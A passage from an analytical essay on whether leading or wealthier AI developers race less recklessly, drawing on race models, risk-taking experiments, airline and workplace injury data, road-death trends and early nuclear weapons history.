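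As an arbitrary example, let α be 0.3, β be 0.2 and g be 0.5, with a discount rate of 12 percent and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 5 and 15 percent a year. The table shows the value of each course to a firm that starts at the threshold, measured in years of its current profit. In the fourth column, the firm is a leader whose rival is too far behind to catch up soon.

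| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival always races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 20.0 | 5.9 | Racing |
| 10% | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 14.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | Pacing |

At 10 percent, both firms would be much better off pacing, but a leader that expects its rival to race forever does better by racing too. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, considers pacing until the rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing after that, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. If the rival will start pacing once it is level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 by their formulas. With the same lead, technology and fear of disaster, Alder could therefore pause or race depending on what it expects its rival to do.

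Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because pacing firms can advance faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 percent, and a hazard of 10 percent is enough to rule out racing by both firms. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the high hazards late in a race.

A firm may also race because it is already in great danger. With a hazard of 10 percent, firms that are level with each other will pause if safety would take less than about 4.3 years to catch up with them. If it would take longer, they race forever, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while still facing the hazard. A leader that postpones caution until it feels secure could therefore wait until a pause is no longer worthwhile.

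### A longer lead can mean less restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their pacing equilibrium, a longer lead can switch a leader from pausing to racing but never from racing to pausing.

Suppose safety needs two years to catch up with Alder, and the hazard is again 10 percent. If Birch is one year behind, Alder gets 8.9 years of current profit by pausing and 8.3 by racing, so it pauses. If Birch is two years behind, pausing is worth only 7.5 years of profit, so Alder races. Alder switches from pausing to racing when its lead reaches about 1.4 years. With a hazard of 20 percent, it switches at about 4.6 years.

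Here, a long lead discourages the leader from pausing because the follower races until it draws level and only then starts to hold back. Each step the follower takes while catching up lowers the leader's profit, so with a longer lead, the leader's profit keeps falling for longer.

The position version is therefore plausible if a developer can use its lead for safety and still win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. It is less plausible if slowing down means giving up the whole lead, because a dominant developer then has more to lose than one that is about to be caught anyway.

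### Hidden capabilities

So far, both firms have been able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new system internal for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races in response.

Pacing can survive longer periods of secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 15 percent, a hazard of 6 percent is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, and pacing survives a delay of at most about 17 months between building a system and revealing it. At 10 percent the limit is about 7.7 years, and at 15 percent or more pacing can survive any delay.

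Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as a possible example. A firm may even gain by committing to reveal its progress, since its rival then has less reason to suspect it of racing in secret.

Openness is more useful when firms have time to react to what they learn, which is why this result differs from the earlier finding that public information can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety in response. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

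The model with secrecy also assumes that a system creates neither profit nor risk until its developer releases it. But an AI that escaped during internal use would be dangerous before its release, which gives outsiders another reason to want early information.

Fudenberg and Koh's previous model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a more pessimistic result. In it, firms can never start again once they stop. If each firm learns about the other's progress very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust between the firms is low, every equilibrium ends that way. Being able to resume development may therefore make it easier for firms to risk a pause.

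### More firms and a prize with negative value

Unlike Fudenberg and Koh, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the AGI, which makes the firm less likely to be first.

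When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. A simple lottery, which is not the paper's own model, illustrates one reason. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, a firm that goes 10 percent faster raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. With ten equal firms, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent. The firm gives up the same amount of safety in its own AGI in both cases, so it has a stronger incentive to trade safety for speed when it has more rivals.

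Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race.

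For example, suppose that AGI built safely is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm. If AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and losing is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. A firm that cannot stop the others would therefore rather win, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

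*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar set of conditions the "suicide region". It concludes that even a very large shared catastrophe does not make firms hold back, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard rules out both firms racing. In the first paper, firms compete for a decisive strategic advantage, which one will take if the other waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms go on earning profits, so neither has to win to benefit from a pause.

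Whether the wealth version of the hypothesis holds also depends on the critical market size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also lower the chance that AGI is catastrophic, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical size, the effect on that chance reverses. A study that found no link between companies' wealth and their safety might therefore have combined markets below and above the critical size.

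### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of a race comes from competition for the prize and how much from the shared danger. It replaces the single lab in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* with three equal labs. As before, AI overtakes top experts after 18 months of racing, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule serving the labs' joint interests would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

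The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and sets the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share. The model calculates the 69 months from these assumptions. Under the common rule, each lab uses only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research, but AI still advances because total computing power doubles every six months.

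A month's delay gives safety research another month, which makes every later system less dangerous, but it also exposes people for longer to each system along the way. At racing speed, the first effect is about four times as large as the second. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only add to the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs following the common rule would slow down.

A month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and by another 2.5 percent because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. The total hazard falls by some amount V if all three labs delay, but by only V/3 if one does, because the other two systems are as dangerous as before. A lab therefore slows down on its own only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V is at least 8.25 percent. Under a common rule that delays all three labs, no lab's chance of winning changes,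 so V needs to be only 0.25 percent.

The table shows the effects of removing the competition for the prize and the shared hazard problem separately. Removing the shared hazard problem means that each lab takes full account of the danger its own research adds.

| What remains | Required V | Share of computing power for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
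| Both | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard problem only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If the shared hazard problem is removed first, removing the contest accounts only for the later fall from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

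The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the race each one causes. The contest makes a month's delay 11 times as harmful to a lab, and the shared hazard problem triples the reduction in hazard that the lab requires in return. Together they make the required reduction 33 times as large.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when it is done first and 20 percent when it is done second, an average of 44 percent. The split matters for the position version because a secure lead would free a lab from the contest but not from the shared hazard problem. If the contest is the smaller cause, even a lab with a secure lead may go much faster than the labs would jointly choose.

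### Whether another lab makes the race worse

In Gan's model, two labs give capability research 11 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, capability research gets 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Four labs give capability research all the computing power that does not go to safety, and the chance reaches 81 percent. Each new lab is another competitor that might win the prize, and it reduces the share of the total danger that any one lab controls.

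These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if all labs keep to the same speed. If each lab brings its own fixed hazard, labs may respond to a new competitor by slowing down. Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates, up to five labs, because the number of dangerous systems grows.

By contrast, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that additional players make the competition less reckless, although the danger arises only when there are at least two. In the model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Polborn also co-wrote the later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions, not because they come from rival schools of thought. The free-riding described earlier, from Choi and colleagues, is another reason why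 competition can slow deployment.

The models give more consistent results for adding a second developer than for adding a fourth. A lone developer has no rival to overtake it. Once there are two, the effect of another competitor depends on whether it brings its own resources, whether its system adds to the danger, and whether others can learn from it.

### When one lab slows down

If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the lab instead cuts its research to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if the same limit applied to all three labs.

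When one lab slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. Near the point where all labs behave alike, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab owns whoever wins, and speed up if it is comparatively small. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do not respond to a very small act of restraint. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that credibly commits to safer and slower development leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

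Open publication would have a much larger effect in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone's progress. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. They would show restraint because no lab could gain a lead, rather than because a leader felt secure. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

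These results all concern speed. Gan fixes safety's share of computing power at 5 percent, so the labs cannot respond to competition by spending less on safety. The share has to be fixed because the labs' payoffs ignore revenue from customers. If labs could choose, they would move computing power from customers to safety without reducing their own payoffs. The model therefore cannot show whether leaders spend more on safety than followers do.

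Gan does consider imposing a higher safety share on every lab. When that share is 25 percent, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Making safety research more productive also leads the labs to race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. In this model, an agreement that covers safety audits but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

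### When the lead shrinks

A leader's advantage can shrink even if its follower's capability stands still. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country that is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and would need 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. If both countries agree to pause, their AI stops improving but computing power keeps growing, so the follower could catch up faster if it broke the agreement. After a two-year pause, it would need 5.7 months.

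Whether a leader in this position speeds up depends on what it expects to happen if the follower catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that has paused has no reason to resume racing as the follower approaches, because both will hold back once they are level. In the racing equilibrium, the leader never pauses. A leader unsure which equilibrium it was in might pause at first and start racing when the follower came close, but the model does not include this uncertainty.

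Gan's formula for the prize suggests the opposite. All the labs in the paper start level, but the formula also gives the value of speed to a lab that is ahead. For a lab two years ahead of two equal rivals, arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff by about 1.3 percent by improving its chance of winning. The gain is 2.1 percent with a one-year lead and 2.5 percent at a tie. The incentive to hurry nearly doubles as a two-year lead disappears, which the position version predicts. But a lab one year ahead would still have a strong reason to hurry.

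In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms choose only once, so no lead can shrink during the race. The closest equivalent to a shrinking lead is a distant follower becoming a serious competitor. That would presumably push the other firms towards speed, as adding a firm to the market does.

The results therefore depend most on whether the first developer to finish wins a prize that the others lose. If so, the leader risks more by being cautious as its lead shrinks. If several developers can all keep earning profits, the leader may accept a tie, provided it trusts its rival to slow down too.

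The effect of slowing down also depends on whose systems are dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause stops the danger from growing until the follower catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's AI can cause a catastrophe too. Some domestic rules then make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the total risk, because they slow the leader late in the period and let a less careful follower catch up when both have very capable systems. A government that measured only the risk from its own companies would conclude that such a rule had reduced risk.

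## Experiments on whether people who fall behind take more risk

Depending on its assumptions, a race model can predict that a follower will wait, give up or cut corners. Experiments can show what people do when they fall behind. Most of them involve gambling or investment, but participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose between safe and unsafe development.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

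In the experiment, people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.

The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The rounds paid very little. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

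At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

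Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

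In the 10 percent condition, the figure was 64 percent. But the researchers added this condition months later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. When the analysis controls for nationality and other personal differences, the lower risk no longer has a statistically significant effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han examined the effect of position after these predictions had failed. Researchers who search their data for patterns will find some that are due to chance, so this finding needs a new experiment to confirm it.

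### When a lead made players more careful

The main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards, to estimate the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe). After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player is ahead multiplies these odds by 0.74 (a log-odds coefficient of -0.296). If a player level with the rival would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time, a player one step ahead would choose it 43 percent of the time and a player one step behind 57 percent.

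The position version of the hypothesis predicts this effect, but the evidence for it is weak. If position made no difference, an effect at least this large would still appear by chance 4.8 percent of the time, barely under the usual limit of 5 percent. That figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for each player's first-round choice. Without the adjustment, it is 11.3 percent.

The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table shows the sum of the relevant coefficients for each case. The last column comes from a second analysis, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others throughout the race.

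| Previous round | Change in log-odds of Unsafe per step ahead | Change in odds | Change in odds, allowing for differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% | −25% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% | +11% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% | +7% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% | +35% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report margins of error for these sums, so the positive figures may be due to chance. However, the evidence is stronger for the difference between players who had just chosen Safe and those who had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.011) than for the effect of a lead after mutual Safe play (p = 0.048).

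The researchers conclude that falling behind increases unsafe choices. But when they estimated a single effect of position for all four cases, each step ahead was associated with 7 to 11 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, an effect not clearly different from zero. Their conclusion therefore depends mainly on what players did after rounds in which both had chosen Safe. Those rounds were a minority, since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall.

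### How players got ahead

In this race, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. A lead of one step means exactly two more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. The rules guarantee this for any outright winner, so it is not evidence that leaders are careless.

The same problem affects the estimates for position, because people who habitually choose Unsafe tend to be ahead, which makes leaders look reckless. Controlling for the first-round choice removes part of this bias and moves the estimates in the direction the hypothesis predicts, from −0.238 to −0.296 after mutual Safe play and from +0.106 to +0.065 for the single effect across all cases. Some of the bias probably remains, because a single choice is a crude measure of habit. The true effect of a lead may therefore be closer to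 what the position version predicts than the estimates in the table are. Giving some players a head start at random would have separated habit from position, but everyone in this experiment started level.

### Copying the rival

A rival's last move predicted behaviour more reliably than position did. In the analysis with a single effect for each factor, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

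Some of this apparent copying may instead come from pairs in which both players happen to be reckless. Each will often choose Unsafe after the other does, even if neither pays attention to the other. In the main analysis, a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Allowing for differences between pairs reduces this to 1.3 times, with a p-value of 0.057. But that adjustment could also remove some real copying, since some pairs may have become reckless because the players copied each other from the start.

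Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the rival's last move. The simulation roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe at each level of risk, although none of these strategies depends on who is ahead. It fits best when players barely favour the strategies that earn more, so it is weak evidence for any particular motive. But it shows that the differences between the three conditions can be explained without a fear of falling behind.

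If companies behave this way, Alder's and Birch's levels of care will rise and fall together, whichever company leads. Birch might cut corners when it falls behind, but Alder would soon do the same. A researcher comparing the two at a single point in time would then find little difference between leader and follower, even if competition had made both less safe.

### Gambling to catch up

Position has a clearer effect in tournaments where players can gamble to overtake each other. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012), Norwegian students competed in groups of three for nine rounds. Each round, every student received 100 units and chose how many to stake on a lottery. They had a one in three chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and otherwise lost it. The student with the most units at the end won 600 kroner, a little over $100, and the other two got only a small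 participation fee.

Among the 60 students who saw everyone's results after every round, leaders staked an average of 47 units and the others 68. After controlling for sex and the previous stake, the researchers estimated that leading reduced the stake by 41 units. Being another 100 units behind the leader added only 3.5 units to the stake.

Luck played a large part in who led, so this is better evidence of how position affects risk-taking than the AI race, where players could get ahead only by taking the unsafe option. But the pattern was less consistent among another 60 students, who saw results and chose their stakes only once every three rounds. In the last three rounds, leaders again staked less than the others, 55 units against 77. In the middle three, they staked more, 62 against 45, although that difference could be due to chance.

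Usvitskiy (2022), in *Strategic risk-taking in dynamic contests*, also found that people chose riskier lotteries when they were behind and safer ones when they were ahead. The size of the lead made no apparent difference, which fits Usvitskiy's theory that any leader will choose the safest option and any follower the riskiest. This does not necessarily contradict the race models in which a narrow leader behaves much like its follower, because players in this contest can change only how much risk they take, whereas developers in the race models also gain speed by cutting safety.

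A leader may also have a reason to take risks. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests between two people who each chose a safe or a risky strategy. The players' choices depended on the size of the lead and on whether their risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together, mostly as the theory predicted.

Suppose Alder is 10 points ahead and Birch takes a gamble that changes its score by zero on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. If Alder plays safe, Birch overtakes it 16 percent of the time. If Alder takes a gamble of the same size with an independent outcome, Birch overtakes it 24 percent of the time, so Alder is better off playing safe. But if the two gambles have a correlation of 0.8, they usually win or lose together, and Birch overtakes Alder only 6 percent of the time. Alder then protects its lead better by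 taking the same risk as Birch than by playing safe.

AI developers that use similar methods may be in this position. If two of them skip the same safety test, they may well have the same failure. The leader can then take the same risks as the follower without much danger of losing its lead, so being ahead would not make it more careful.

Position still affects risk-taking when the rewards are larger. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero studied professionals competing for large prizes. Competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. If AI companies behave like these professionals, the companies just behind the leaders will take the most risk.

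### Followers that give up

In experiments on patent races, players pay to move faster, and the first to finish wins a prize. Players make no choices about safety, but the experiments show whether falling behind makes people try harder.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 races between pairs drawn from 94 participants. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 points, which cost them 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both made an effort, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The researchers gave some players a head start of 2 or 4 points, and players took turns having one.

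In the longer races, leaders put in slightly less effort than level players (an average of 1.47 against 1.65), which fits the idea that a lead relieves pressure, but followers put in much less (0.84). Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. In theory, a follower two or more points behind should stop investing. Followers in the experiment kept investing, but their effort fell with experience, from 1.10 to 0.95 in sessions that began with long races and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short ones.

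*Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an older experiment, found less difference between leaders and followers. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the end of the race, but the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment the way theory predicted.

Followers gambled in the tournaments but gave up in Kassab and Xie's races, probably because failure cost them different amounts. A student losing Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournament could stake everything on the lottery and end up no worse off, because second and third place paid the same. Unsafe choices also cost the loser nothing in the AI race. In the patent race, the loser still had to pay for all its effort, so a follower with little chance of winning saved money by stopping.

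A real AI company that falls behind is in both situations. Buying more computing power is expensive whether or not the company catches up, but skipping a safety test saves time and money. It may therefore spend less on the race as a whole and still skimp on safety in the work it continues. If its safety budget fell, the company might be neglecting safety or withdrawing from the race. Safety's share of its total budget would help show which.

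Competitors may also find it easier to cooperate when they are level. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo in which players could do research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Their early cooperation resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms may hold back together once they are level. That they later stopped suggests that restraint early in the AI race may not last until its end.

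### From players to companies

The AI race experiment differs from competition between companies in ways that could make its players either more or less careful than companies. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas companies are less careful because others bear some of the harm. But the players had only a few pounds at stake. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about a 50 percent chance of losing everything. Many people may accept that risk in a 20-minute game but not for a company they had spent years building.

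The rule that only winners could suffer a setback probably exaggerates the effect of falling behind. A follower that expected to lose had little reason to avoid Unsafe choices, since they carried no risk if it lost and could help it catch up and win. A real follower has more reason to be careful, because a large enough disaster would harm it even if it lost the race.

Each participant also played only one race, against a stranger. The followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment changed their behaviour as they gained experience, so people who had played the AI race several times might have behaved differently. Companies have reputations, customers and regulators to consider, and rivals who can remember what they did.

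None of these experiments tests the wealth version of the hypothesis, because the researchers did not make some players richer than others before the race and compare their choices. They also leave out an important part of the position version. A leader in the AI race experiment could choose Safe and give up some speed, but could not use the lead to make the unsafe option less dangerous, as a leading AI company can.

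## Evidence from other industries and earlier technology races

Airlines and manufacturers have good and bad years financially, unlike the players in those experiments. Their accident records go back decades, so researchers can check whether real firms become less careful when they are short of money.

### Profits, debt and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. It used each airline's margin from the previous year, so that an accident's effect on profits could not be mistaken for its cause. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

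This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. It might also reflect managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the estimate became larger and more precise. The same airline tended to have more accidents after a year of low profits, which a permanent difference in management cannot explain.

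The effect came mainly from small airlines. Among them, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. The contrast was sharper in reports of near misses and other hazards from 1981 to 1986, although airlines differ in how honestly they report. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports at small airlines and slightly more at large ones. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors gave them less freedom to cut corners. If either is right, extra profit makes little difference to safety at a company that already has easy access to money or a strict regulator.

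According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were less safe when they were close to their profit target and a small saving could decide whether they met it. This resembles the tournaments in which competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, and it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more money brings more safety.

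Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used a much larger sample, with injury records from 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. That is larger than the effect earlier researchers had estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Injuries were not associated with a firm's debt in later years, so they are less likely to have driven firms into debt.

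But firms choose how much to borrow, and those that borrow heavily may differ in other ways. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that raised or lowered some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared the affected firms' workplaces with similar workplaces elsewhere. The third column of the table scales each result to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Firms affected | Implied change in injuries | Main weakness |
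|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Firms with profits abroad gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Loses significance in one check that compares workplaces in the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Firms with debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, at 19 firms |

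Each of these results is open to doubt, but to explain them all, a single hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries also rise after firms break the terms of their loans and creditors press them to cut costs. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss one contrary result, Filer and Golbe's finding that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study's sample was small, though, and a firm can make a workplace more dangerous without breaking a rule.

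The neglect probably hurt the firms themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimate that each injury cost a firm $99,000, partly because workers expect higher pay for dangerous jobs. A firm short of cash may skip safety measures that would eventually pay for themselves because it has to pay for them up front.

More revenue can also make a workplace more dangerous. When the price of a metal rises, a mine earns more, but each hour it stops for maintenance also costs it more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules in US metal mines. Both fell after shocks that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable. Similarly, an AI company in a booming market has more money for safety but loses more from each month of delay.

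All these researchers measured slack, the money or time a firm can spare. None of them recorded whether a firm was ahead of its rivals. A lead may bring slack, so their results are evidence about the wealth version of the hypothesis and only indirectly about the position version. The results also suggest that any gain in safety is reversible. If Birch became careful because it was rich, it could become careless again after one bad year, while its models remained as capable as before.

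### Road deaths and national income

Road deaths offer the closest safety equivalent of the environmental Kuznets curve. Between 1975 and 1998, road deaths per person fell by 63 percent in Canada and rose by 237 percent in Colombia. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (2003 working paper, published as an article in 2005), Kopits and Cropper studied 88 countries from 1963 to 1999 with much the same equation that economists use for pollution. They also tried a more flexible version that joins straight segments instead of assuming a smooth hump.

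In Kopits and Cropper's preferred version, traffic deaths per person rise with income until it reaches $8,600 per person, in 1985 dollars, and then fall. Most European countries had about that income in the early 1970s, according to Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World*. Across the eight versions Kopits and Cropper tried, the turning point ranged from $4,825 to $10,784. This range is narrow compared with the estimates for sulfur dioxide, and many countries in the data had incomes well past the turning point.

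Deaths per person equal vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle. In the preferred version, vehicles per person never fall as countries grow richer, so the whole decline in deaths per person comes from fewer deaths per vehicle. At an income of about $4,000, a 1 percent rise in income raises vehicles per person by about 1.6 percent and lowers deaths per vehicle by about 0.9 percent, so deaths per person rise by about 0.7 percent. Above about $13,700, the same rise in income raises vehicles per person by only 0.2 percent and lowers deaths per vehicle by 1.2 percent, so deaths per person fall by about 1 percent.

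Driving was therefore becoming safer long before the turning point. On the curve fitted for India, deaths per 100,000 vehicles fall from 360 to 120 as income rises from $1,200 to $4,400, but deaths per person keep rising because the number of vehicles grows even faster. A critic looking at total deaths during those years would have seen neglect even as car makers saw great progress in deaths per vehicle. Total AI incidents could likewise rise while incidents per user fall.

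Not all of the improvement came from safety efforts. As people buy cars, fewer of them are pedestrians, who are the most likely to die in a crash. Resources' *Declining Traffic Fatalities* describes a follow-up study of industrialised countries in which Kopits and Cropper attributed part of the fall to less alcohol abuse and better medical care, which governments had chosen to pay for. They attributed another part to there being fewer young drivers, which was not a result of safety spending.

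At any given income, road deaths per person fell over the years in rich countries and rose in India, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Kopits and Cropper projected from these trends that worldwide deaths would rise by about a quarter between 2010 and 2020, to 1.2 million. The World Health Organization later estimated 1.19 million deaths for 2021, but this was about 5 percent below its figure for 2010. Many countries apparently did better than expected for their incomes, perhaps because they could copy seat belts, helmet laws and safer road designs that richer countries had developed.

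### Locks on nuclear weapons

Countries do not compete to have the fewest road deaths, so evidence on road deaths cannot show how being ahead affects safety. Earlier technology races can, because historians know who was ahead and when each side took precautions. But races are often well known because something went wrong. Few books or public inquiries cover followers that caught up carefully and without deaths, so famous cases over-represent disasters. Rose's data avoid this problem because they include the years when an airline had no accidents.

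The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Throughout the 1950s the United States was far ahead, and it took risks that its rival did not. It spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies and kept some bombers in the air carrying nuclear bombs. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke apart over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell.

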